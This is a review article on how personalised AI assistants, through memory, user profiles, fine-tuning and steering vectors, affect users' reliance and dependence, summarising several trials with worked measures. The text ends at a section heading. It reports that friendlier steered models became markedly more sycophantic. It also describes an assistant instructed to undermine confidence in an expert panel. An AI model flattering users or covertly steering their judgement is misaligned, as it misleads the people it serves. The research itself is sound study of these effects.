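# How personalised AI assistants affect users' dependence and reliance

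## What personalisation, reliance and dependence mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Early versions started every conversation with no record of the user. Most assistants now keep some record and adjust their answers to it, which is called personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines personalisation as a process by which an AI system adapts its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user.

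Recommender systems and targeted advertising were personalising what people see long before chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues describe a concern from research on these systems, that they can shape a person's preferences while seeming only to serve them. AI assistants also give advice in conversation, on anything from a tax form to a marriage. Personalisation might make people follow that advice more readily, come back for it more often, or lose the ability to do without it. These are separate outcomes, and a study that measures one may provide little evidence about the others.

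### Three ways to fit an assistant to one person

Ruth, a hypothetical user, is a nurse who works nights and is thinking of retraining as a teacher. She asks an assistant whether to resign. A model with no information about her can offer only general advice about savings and career changes.

The simplest remedy is a set of custom instructions, which Ruth writes herself. She might say that she is a nurse, works nights and wants short answers. The software adds this text to the model's input every time she asks something, without changing the model itself. A user profile is added to the input in the same way, but Ruth doesn't have to write it herself. Akbulut and colleagues gave their participants a long survey about their lives and personalities, then used a language model to turn each person's answers into a prose description. For example, a score of four out of five became "often stays on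 task". For one group, they included this description in the input of every conversation.

Memory draws on what Ruth has said before. If she mentioned a mortgage in March and a quarrel with her ward manager in April, the software can take both into account when she asks about her notice in June. It can do this by summarising each conversation and adding the summary to later ones, or by searching her old conversations when they seem relevant. The record grows without any effort from her and may include things she has forgotten saying. A remark she made in a bad week can also affect the advice she gets after things have improved.

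The third method changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. In preference fine-tuning, a developer collects Ruth's choices between pairs of answers and adjusts the weights so that answers like the ones she picked become more likely. If she usually picked the encouraging answer, the model will tend to be encouraging even when its input contains nothing about her. *Guardian Angels*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025), proposes a much more extensive version, a personal model meant to emulate its user's values and preferences and to keep learning from them.

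The third method is the hardest for a user to inspect or correct. Ruth has no way to find the part of a model's weights that concerns her ward manager, whereas she could read a profile and delete a line.

Where the model runs is separate from how it is personalised. Under local deployment, it runs on hardware that Ruth controls instead of on a company's servers, and it can have a profile, a memory, retrained weights, or none of these. Transparency is also separate, and concerns what Ruth can see of the information the assistant holds about her or of the ways it is trying to influence her. Local deployment does not guarantee that she sees this information, since she may never open the memory file on her own laptop, and a company could show her everything it stores about her on its servers.

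### What the main assistants offered in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Separate settings adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of its replies and its use of emoji. Users can view and correct a summary of what the system has retained, and a "Sources" panel sometimes lists the material behind an answer. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the panel may not show every factor that shaped a response.

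Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude saves individual topics during a conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one. It does not save subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. An experimental feature lets users import memory from another assistant or export it to one.

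For Gemini, Google's *Personal Intelligence* combines custom instructions and past chats with data from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. The feature is optional, and in August 2026 it was still in beta and unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. A "Try without personalization" button, which Google described in March, regenerates an answer without the personal data, so users can compare the two versions. Microsoft's Copilot retains details from conversations and, if the user allows it, adds data from Bing, MSN and Edge. Users can ask Copilot "What do you know about me?" to get a summary. Microsoft can also use the conversation history to personalise advertisements, though users can refuse this.

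All of these features work by giving information to a shared model. OpenAI and Microsoft may also train on users' conversations, depending on their settings, but that training changes the models everybody uses. None of the four companies describes a consumer feature that trains separate weights for one person, so findings about individually fine-tuned models concern a kind of personalisation that most users of these products do not yet have.

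### Reliance, overreliance and three kinds of dependence

Reliance is a behaviour, which *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) defines as following the AI's advice in a decision. Ruth relies on her assistant when she asks how much notice she must give and puts its answer in her resignation letter. If her contract requires three months and the assistant said one, she has overrelied. Ignoring a correct answer would have been underreliance. A fall in reliance is therefore not an improvement in itself. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as using good advice and rejecting bad advice, so a warning label that led people to reject both would not achieve it.

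Dependence lasts longer than any one decision. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, contrast functional trust in a tool with a habitual or automatic use of it, which often brings less autonomy or less critical effort. It helps to divide dependence further by what the person would miss:

- Emotional dependence: Ruth turns to the assistant for comfort after every shift and feels uneasy without it.
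- Skill dependence: she used to write her own reports, and after a year of handing them over she can no longer do it well.
- Supplier dependence: her history and settings sit with one company, which can change the assistant, raise its price or withdraw it.

Some evidence suggests that people experience the emotional and practical sides of dependence separately. Yankouskaya and colleagues gave 526 people in the UK 26 statements about language models and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. The final scale kept twelve statements in two groups, one about support with decisions and mental tasks and the other about treating the model as a companion. The first group is close to skill dependence but not the same, since a person may rely on an assistant every day and still manage well alone. The scale has no separate part for supplier dependence.

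In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 US residents aged 18 to 25 about their chatbot use. Of the 74 who agreed that they were dependent, only five used chatbots for companionship. Many described handing over schoolwork or decisions. One programmer had noticed their coding skills fading as they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it.

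One kind of dependence can rise while another falls. If Ruth moves her assistant to her own laptop, no company can take it away, but she may still prefer it to her friends. If the model becomes more accurate, her overreliance will fall because she will follow fewer wrong answers. But she may also practise less and so lose her skills faster.

Attitudes can also change without a detectable change in behaviour. In an experiment with 407 people, Yazan and colleagues found that tailored explanations and a warm tone changed how much an assistant lowered people's confidence in a panel of experts, but had no detectable effect on their decisions. Akbulut and colleagues found that feelings of closeness grew over five daily conversations, with or without personalisation. They tested for overreliance only at the end, so their trial can compare overreliance between groups but cannot show whether it grew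 alongside closeness.

Sycophancy is an assistant agreeing with, validating or mirroring a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons they can weigh, although definitions differ in their details.

### How researchers measure reliance

Many experiments borrow a format from research on human advice, which psychologists call the judge-advisor framework. A person gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. For choices between options, the usual measure is the switch fraction:

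switch fraction = people who change to match the AI ÷ people who first disagreed with it

Suppose 100 people each judge whether a different photograph is genuine, and 60 of them initially disagree with the AI. After seeing its verdict, 24 of the 60 switch to it. The switch fraction counts only people who initially disagreed, so it is 24 ÷ 60, or 40 per cent. A simpler measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of all 100 people whose final answer matches the AI's. If the other 40 keep their answers, it is 64 per cent, but that includes those 40, who already agreed with the AI before seeing its verdict.

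Neither figure shows whether people were right to follow the AI's advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, points out. To measure that, researchers need to know the correct answers. Suppose the AI was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements and wrong in 20, and that 18 people switched to a right answer and 6 to a wrong one. By the definitions in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance is 6 ÷ 20, or 30 per cent, and under-reliance is 22 ÷ 40, or 55 per cent. These people's bigger problem was ignoring good advice, which the switch fraction of 40 per cent does not show.

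The switch fraction has two other weaknesses. It can count people who changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 9.5 per cent of those whose first decision already matched the assistant's argument moved away from it afterwards. The switch fraction can also miss reliance on a personalised assistant, because an assistant that mirrors its user's views from the start produces few disagreements and so few switches to count, however much the user relies on its approval.

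Some experiments don't record what participants would have answered before seeing the AI's advice. For these, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often people accept advice by comparing those who saw it with a control group who did not. If 50 per cent of the control group disagrees with the AI on a case, but only 30 per cent of the advised group does, advice has reduced disagreement by 20 of a possible 50 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 0.4. This rate describes the group and cannot identify which individuals accepted the advice.

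For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Ruth guesses that her teacher training will cost £8,000. The assistant suggests £12,000, and she settles on £9,000. She has moved £1,000 of the £4,000 between her guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it gives erratic results when the two are very close. Averages can also mislead, since 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people adopted it fully and half ignored it. The weight also does not measure accuracy, so it would still be 0.25 if the true cost was £7,500 and Ruth's revision took her further from it.

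A more direct way to test overreliance is to give people bad suggestions and count how many they accept. After the last of five sessions, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for new uses for a paperclip and promised a bonus for plausible ones. They saw 20 AI suggestions, ten of which were meant to be impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The score was the number of impossible uses each participant submitted. Everyone saw the same suggestions, so the task tests whether days of tailored conversation make people less critical in general, not whether they accept bad advice that fits their own lives. The scoring is also rough in places. For example, replacing a compass needle was counted as impossible, but a magnetised steel paperclip can do it.

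Ruth's actual question, whether to leave nursing, has no known correct answer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that when questions are this personal, appropriate use is hard to tell apart from overreliance, and that chat logs often don't show whether the user followed the advice. They instead count how often people ask a model to judge or decide for them. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) lists a related measure, delegation, which records how often a person lets the system make the whole decision. Neither measure shows whether people were worse off as a result.

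Dependence is harder to observe in a short experiment, so most researchers ask people about it. Respondents to the scale by Yankouskaya and colleagues rate each statement from 1 to 6, with no neutral midpoint. One candidate statement was "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making". Such scales are inexpensive and can measure feelings that chat logs don't record, but their accuracy depends on how well people know themselves. When 52 people donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues, the histories showed that they had under-reported how often they asked for judgements and decisions.

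Scales can also miss dependence because of their wording. The 74 young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent disagreed, on average, with the statements on existing dependence scales. Many of these scales borrow from research on addiction, so a low score may mean only that someone does not feel like an addict. A questionnaire cannot establish that a skill has faded. For that, researchers would have to test what the person can do without the assistant.

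## Two long trials of assistants that remember their users

A single-session experiment cannot properly test an assistant's memory, because the assistant has no earlier conversations to remember. Two trials ran for longer. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI model on five consecutive days. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 UK adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. Both trials randomly assigned some participants an assistant with memory, so differences between the groups should reflect the memory rather than the kind of person who chooses to turn it on.

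### How the researchers gave the models a memory

Akbulut and colleagues divided participants into three arms. In the control arm, the model started afresh each day. In the memory arm, it had a summary of earlier conversations. In the survey arm, it had the participant's survey-based profile from the first day. Each session lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as a person who drains the participant's energy, an old hurt, or a difficult conversation the participant needed to have.

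In both personalised arms, the model was instructed to use its information about the user without mentioning it. For example, it could suggest the library as a good place to study without saying that the user likes quiet. People in the memory and survey arms still rated the answers as more personal than people in the control arm did (d = 0.67 and 0.79, respectively). The d statistic is the difference between groups divided by the unexplained spread in people's ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

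Kirk and colleagues used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B and kept each conversation to between five and ten minutes. For 999 participants, about half the total, the model had summaries of earlier conversations from the second day on. The summaries recorded facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, advice already given, and any statements the model had made about its own identity. The other 997 participants used a model with no record of them. When asked whether the model seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose model had the summaries gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others.

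The researchers also randomly assigned how strongly the model behaved like a friend and whether the participant discussed personal wellbeing or UK policy. Each assignment was independent of the others, so participants using models with a memory and those using models without one had much the same mix of friendliness and topics. Comparing the two groups therefore isolates the effect of the memory.

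### Closeness grew with or without personalisation

After every session, Akbulut and colleagues showed participants seven pictures of two circles, ranging from barely touching to almost merged, and asked which one best described their relationship with the AI. Closeness rose at about the same rate in all three arms, by about 0.15 of a step per session, or a little over half a step from the first day to the fifth. Its average over the week was 4.16 in the control arm, 4.18 in the memory arm and 4.22 in the survey arm. These results are consistent with a memory effect of up to about 0.3 of a step in either direction, but not with a large one.

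Ratings of the model's competence and usefulness also rose, again without a detectable difference between the arms. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. Their explanation is reasonable, but every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't separate growing familiarity with the model from familiarity with the questions.

The results after four weeks were similar. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of memory on how likeable, engaging or helpful people thought the model was. They also found no effect on emotional health, a score based mainly on questions about depression, anxiety and wellbeing, or on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with friends and family. They concluded overall that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had no detectable effect.

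They report two exceptions. On a scale from 0 ("more like a tool") to 100 ("more like a friend"), memory moved people 2.98 points towards friend (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 5.50). It also raised ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 4.53 points out of 100. Both shifts are small, and the average participant still thought of the model as a tool. One possible reason is that this memory kept the model's statements about itself, so the user met the same character each day. The summaries in the DeepMind trial had no section for such statements.

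### Following advice

The most direct evidence on overreliance comes from the paperclip task at the end of the DeepMind trial, in which participants could copy possible and impossible uses from an AI's list. On average, people in the memory arm submitted 0.12 more impossible uses than the control arm, and people in the survey arm 0.17 more, out of ten on offer. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Based on the published standard errors, the true increase in either arm is unlikely to exceed about 0.5 or 0.6 uses.

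People in the memory arm submitted more of the plausible uses, by about half a suggestion out of ten (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). If the effect is real, it isn't overreliance, since these were good suggestions. But Akbulut and colleagues had not specified this comparison in advance and did not correct for the other comparisons they made. Among a few dozen such tests, one or two will usually reach this level by chance. The survey arm's increase of 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

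Each day, participants also rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would act on the advice they had just received. Personalisation lowered these ratings at first. After the first session, they were 0.34 points lower in the memory arm and 0.39 points lower in the survey arm than in the control arm. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have been put off by a model that appeared to know them before any rapport had formed.

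That explanation cannot hold for the memory arm, because its model had no memories on the first day. According to a footnote in the paper, the model had only the instructions to personalise, and these may account for the difference. They told the model that it knew a lot about the user, which was not yet true, and that it should give very few generic answers. Unlike the published control instructions, those published for the personalised arms also told the model to match the user's tone and emotional intensity.

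This accident makes the first-day memory arm a useful comparison for the survey arm. Both models had nearly the same instructions, but only the survey model had a real profile. Their ratings differed by 0.05 of a point, so most of the early drop probably came from the instructions and very little from the personal information.

Willingness to act on the advice then rose in every arm, by 0.08 of a point per session in the control arm. It rose slightly faster in the survey arm, while the memory arm's rate did not differ detectably from the control arm's. Extending those trends to the fifth day leaves both personalised arms about 0.2 to 0.3 of a point below the control arm. These ratings do not suggest that personalisation made the advice more compelling, though people who say they would act on advice may not do so.

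Kirk and colleagues tested influence more directly, with weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but reserved those results for a separate paper. Their published figures on reliance come from two weekly statements, one about wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or advice.

### What people disclosed, and whom they would ask

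An assistant can remember only what users tell it, so if memory encouraged people to disclose more, the assistant would have more to remember. Akbulut and colleagues found some evidence that memory has this effect. Participants' ratings of how intimate the conversations had been did not differ between arms. But the researchers also had a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. The count rose over the week in every arm, and it rose faster in the memory arm. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.052). The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences.

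People may therefore tell an assistant with a memory more than they realise. But a favourite film and a family secret are counted the same way, so the count can't show whether people revealed anything sensitive. The tests found no significant difference in regret about sharing information or in how creepy the model seemed, although a caption in the paper suggests that survey profiles may increase regret and that memory makes the model less creepy.

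Among the outcomes that Akbulut and colleagues had specified in advance, one difference between the arms remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Before and after the five days, the researchers asked participants how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, and an AI chatbot. By the end, people in all three arms were most comfortable with the chatbot. Comfort with human advisers had fallen in the control and memory arms, while comfort with friends and experts had stayed about the same in the survey arm. On a seven-point scale, the survey arm's advantage over the control arm was 0.30 points for experts, which was significant after the correction, and 0.25 points for friends, which was not.

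Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more human than one drawing on a bank of survey answers, which feels like a machine and so makes a poor substitute for a person. This does not easily explain why people in the control arm also became less comfortable asking other people, since their model recalled nothing from one day to the next. The drop in comfort may not be due to AI at all, because participants had spent a week thinking about people who had hurt or drained them, and no comparison group did the same with a notebook or a friend.

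In exploratory results on social norms, participants overall were more willing after the trial to accept that people seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. But participants in both personalised arms endorsed seeking advice less than those in the control arm, by 0.22 of a point with memory and 0.15 with a survey profile. This is some evidence against the idea that personalisation makes people embrace AI advice. Participants' general confidence in their ability to solve problems did not differ between the arms.

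### A friendly manner had larger effects than memory

A model shows relationship-seeking behaviour when it acts as a friend. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual disclosures about itself and signs of interest in the user. The researchers controlled its strength with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations.

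A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them on to the next layer. Kirk and colleagues changed the activations at one layer near the middle of the model:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +0.5 and +1 it becomes increasingly friendly, and at −0.5 and −1 increasingly cold and formal. Each participant had one of these five settings for the whole month.

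To find v, the researchers assembled 15,896 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They left the model's weights alone and adjusted only v. For each example, the training procedure computed a margin:

margin = d × β × [log(P′ seeking ÷ P seeking) − log(P′ avoiding ÷ P avoiding)]

P is the probability that the original model gives a reply, and P′ is the probability after the change. The procedure set d to +1 or −1 at random, adding v when d was +1 and subtracting it when d was −1. (This d is unrelated to the effect size d.) The constant β, set at 0.1, limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. Suppose that adding v doubles the probability of the friendly reply and halves that of the cold one. The bracket is then log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39, and the margin is 0.139. Training pushes the margins up. When d is −1 the sign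 flips, so the same vector scores well only if subtracting it makes the cold reply more likely.

The researchers steered the models to be friendly instead of using a simpler written instruction, which participants could have overridden. In simulated conversations where users asked the model to change its manner partway through, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

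The table gives the average effect of each feature in points on scales from 0 to 100. It compares memory with no memory, emotional topics with political ones, and friendly models with cold ones.

| Outcome in the trial by Kirk and colleagues | Memory | Emotional topics | Relationship-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | none detected | none detected | +7.40 |
| Likeable | none detected | +2.08 | +5.44 |
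| Helpful | none detected | −4.34 | none detected |
| More like a friend than a tool | +2.98 | +5.72 | +14.48 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +4.53 | +5.42 | +11.01 |

Relationship-seeking moved people towards "friend" almost five times as far as memory did. It also increased their sadness when the week's conversations ended (by 6.04 points), their sense that the AI understood them (by 10.34) and their reliance (by 2.71). Emotional topics had a larger effect on reliance, at 8.61 points, and this effect grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. Part of it may come from the reliance questions, because someone who has discussed their sleep or career has more advice to act on than someone who has debated government policy.

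The comparison also puts memory at some disadvantage, because the relationship-seeking figures compare friendly models with deliberately cold ones, a wider contrast than most users will meet. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at λ = 0.28, already on the friendly side. Engagement and attachment peaked at about +0.5 and were lower at +1, the strongest dose.

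Friendlier versions of the model were also more sycophantic. The average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than participants experienced. People may have liked the friendly models partly because the models agreed with them, and the trial cannot separate the effects of friendliness and sycophancy.

Among people whose model kept no record of them, those with a friendly model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one rated theirs. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion of personalisation may help explain why real memory added so little.

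### Liking less, wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Ruth, the nurse from the previous section, might find her evening conversations with an assistant duller than in the first week and still miss them on a night without one.

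Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. Friendly models began 11 points ahead of cold ones in engagement, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, as people found the friendly models less engaging and the cold ones more so. The researchers measured wanting by asking each week how sad people felt that the conversations were over. That sadness rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and more steeply with friendlier models. Meanwhile, people came to feel less understood by the AI.

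Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, so the rise could partly reflect the end of a month-long routine. Other measures, however, suggest that wanting increased. People who had used friendly models were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used cold ones, and emotional topics raised this intention by 7.50 points. At the end of the trial, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI rather than finish at once. The average rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly between friendly and cold models.

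The researchers then sorted participants by the direction in which each person's liking and wanting had moved. Both rose for 45.2 per cent and both fell for 18.1 per cent. Another 13.8 per cent came to like the model more while wanting it less. The remaining 23.0 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency formation. To express how much each feature raised the risk of this pattern, they borrowed a measure from epidemiology:

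number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

For every 23 people given a friendly model instead of a cold one, about one more would show the pattern, a rise of 4.3 percentage points. The number was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. For people who had both a friendly model and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, it was 11, a rise of about nine percentage points. None of the three comparisons concerned memory.

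The word "harm" overstates the result, because people were sorted only by the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell a little and whose sadness grew a little counted the same as someone whose attachment had become a problem. Nobody made a clinical assessment. Friendly models had no measurable effect, for better or worse, on scores from the mental health questionnaires over the month. People assigned emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

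A second group of 1,506 people talked to the AI in only one session. A month later, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had spent the month discussing emotional topics with it, and worse than that of people who had discussed politics. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm, but that people might have benefited more from spending the time on something else. The comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

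### From assigned conversations to years of chosen use

The trials lasted five days and four weeks, which gave the assistants little information to remember. Before their last session, participants in the DeepMind trial had talked to the model for at most 80 minutes, and those in the four-week trial for about three hours at most. Someone who has used an assistant daily for two years may have a record hundreds of times longer, perhaps with their email and calendar attached. The topic in the DeepMind trial also changed every day, so notes about Monday's conversation were of limited use on Tuesday. Someone who returns to the same illness, lawsuit or novel for months would benefit much more from the assistant's memory and lose much more without it.

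The trends within the trials are a poor guide to what happens later. In the four-week trial, people came to see the AI as more of a tool or more of a friend by the end of the first week, and that view then stayed stable. The reliance gap between emotional and political topics was still growing when the trial ended, and the appeal of the friendly models was still shrinking. A five-day trial could have detected the first of these changes but might easily have missed the other two.

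The researchers also paid participants to return each day, so neither trial could show whether an assistant's memory draws people back when they are free to stop. The researchers did not test whether anyone's skills had faded. Supplier dependence could not develop, because participants had stored nothing with the model that they needed to keep.

How much people choose to use an assistant has predicted their outcomes better than which version they were assigned. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversation, but they did not randomise memory. The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported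 that voice users were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users once the analysis adjusted for time spent. But the assigned mode had changed how long people talked, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create misleading differences.

In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes whichever version they had. This is a correlation, so heavy use might have made people lonelier and more dependent, or people whose lives were getting harder might have talked to the chatbot more.

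A later experiment avoids that ambiguity by starting from people's existing habits. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4 per cent of whom used AI mainly for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. After two weeks, the fourteen-day group was less lonely than the one-day group (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03; a standardised difference would be small), and the difference remained two weeks after they had resumed using AI. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

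Zhao and colleagues removed the whole assistant, so their result does not show how much memory or a friendly manner contributed. Surveys can follow voluntary use for longer. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. But people in such surveys choose how much to use AI, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. A more direct test of personalisation would recruit people who have long used an assistant, switch off its memory for a random half of them, and record over several months how often each group returned and how well they managed without the assistant.

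## Experiments with tailored advice, arguments and writing help

In a single-task experiment, researchers can change one feature of an assistant's answers, keep the rest the same, and see whether people follow the tailored version more. These experiments have produced conflicting results, and much of the conflict arises because researchers tailored different things and compared them with different alternatives.

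### The same arguments in four versions

Yazan and colleagues set their experiment in Harborview, a fictional city that faces worsening floods and is considering StormShield, a system of barriers that adjusts itself using sensors. A panel of experts has identified the project's risks and recommends a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. The 407 participants, all from the UK, said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

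Participants then questioned an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used counterarguments the researchers had written in advance, and did not recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. Afterwards, participants decided on the budget again and updated their confidence.

Yazan and colleagues gave every participant the same counterarguments but varied the presentation in two ways. The first was contextualisation, which means framing a message in terms of the recipient's life. The contextualised assistant said it would explain the matter through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, then used analogies from that field. Ruth, the nurse from earlier sections, might have read that a flood sensor is like a monitor beside a hospital bed. The second feature was warmth, in the form of greetings, praise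 such as "Great question" and emojis. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an assistant with both features, one or neither.

| Version of the assistant | Participants | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving the budget to rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 102 | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60.3%) |
| Neutral, with personal references | 103 | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54.2%) |
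| Warm, no personal references | 102 | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (57.5%) |
| Warm, with personal references | 100 | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56.4%) |

The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts most. Adding either personal references or warmth cut its effect by more than half, but adding both cut it by much less. Statisticians call this a crossover interaction, because the effect of one feature changes direction depending on whether the other is present. After adjusting for differences in personality, AI literacy and chatbot use, Yazan and colleagues estimated the effect of personal references separately for each tone:

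effect with a neutral tone = −7.6 points

effect with a warm tone = +4.1 points

interaction = 4.1 − (−7.6) = 11.7 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the interaction runs from 2.3 to 21.1 points, so its size is very uncertain. The gain of 4.1 points with a warm tone could easily be due to chance. The estimated persuasive effect of the warm, personalised assistant was 3.6 points smaller than that of the plain one. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that personal references make a plain assistant more persuasive, and some evidence that they can make it less so.

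Answer length cannot explain the crossover. Personal references added about 21 words to an average answer of 98, and because those words were not about the budget, they could have diluted the argument. But they added the same number of words to the warm answers, where persuasion did not fall. Yazan and colleagues suggest that mentioning someone's job may suit a friendly speaker and seem out of place from a neutral one. They did not ask participants how natural the answers seemed, so this explanation is untested.

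Decisions showed no such pattern. Of the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 57 per cent switched to rejecting it, with rates ranging from 54 to 60 per cent across the four versions. Yazan and colleagues detected no difference between the versions. However, each rate is based on about 70 people, so a comparison of any two has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, and the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

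Yazan and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the AI over the experts. The assistant probably influenced them, since a far smaller share of those who first rejected the budget moved the other way. But no group made the decision twice without talking to an AI, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. No group read the same counterarguments from a human critic either, so people may have switched because they found the arguments convincing, whatever their source. The experts also had no chance to reply.

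These gaps do not affect the comparison between the four versions, which is the part that concerns personalisation. The lack of personal stakes might affect it, because nobody would have lived with the flood or paid for the barrier. People may attend more closely to advice about their own lives, and a reference to their circumstances might then influence them more.

### An assistant that used only what the writer had highlighted

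A much smaller experiment found that personalisation did increase reliance. *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 46 people on subjects such as vaping and social media. Each participant first read two newspaper articles with opposing views and could highlight passages in them. While writing, they could ask OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for claims, evidence or rebuttals and insert its text into their drafts.

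The study personalised the model's source material. The model drew only on the passages they had highlighted for 24 participants, and on the full articles for the other 22, regardless of what they had highlighted. Participants knew which material the model was using. The model had no profile of any participant's personality, background or writing style.

Qin and colleagues measured reliance as a share of the final essay:

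AI reliance = AI-written words left unchanged ÷ all words in the submitted essay

The average was 0.92 in the highlights group and 0.71 in the full-article group (p = 0.003). The highlights group accepted 49 per cent of the passages the model offered, compared with 31 per cent in the full-article group. On seven-point scales, the highlights group reported a weaker sense of autonomy (4.39 against 5.38) and of owning the text (3.72 against 4.80).

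The highlights group had higher reliance scores mainly because people in it added less of their own writing. Their essays averaged 415 words, against 515 in the full-article group. Multiplying average length by average score gives a rough count of 380 unchanged AI words per essay in the highlights group and 365 in the full-article group. That leaves about 30 words that people wrote or revised themselves in the highlights group and 150 in the full-article group. Reliance also varied much more in the full-article group, where some people relied on the model far less than others.

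Qin and colleagues attribute the result to "feeding the AI", meaning that people highlighted text to give the model material instead of to work out what mattered to them. The highlights group marked 45 per cent of the words in the articles, compared with 5 per cent in the other group, and spent about three minutes longer reading. Within the highlights group, people who highlighted more also accepted a larger share of the model's suggestions and felt less ownership of the essay.

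People may instead have relied more on the AI because they felt they had already done their part by choosing the material. The suggestions may also have suited their essays better and needed less editing, although the groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the AI matched their ideas and expectations. Qin and colleagues did not assess the essays' quality, so they cannot say whether the extra reliance was overreliance.

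The finding may not extend to assistants that build up a memory in the background, without the user's help. Participants had to supply the model with material themselves and knew it would receive nothing else, so they had a reason to highlight freely.

### Whether tailored arguments persuade more

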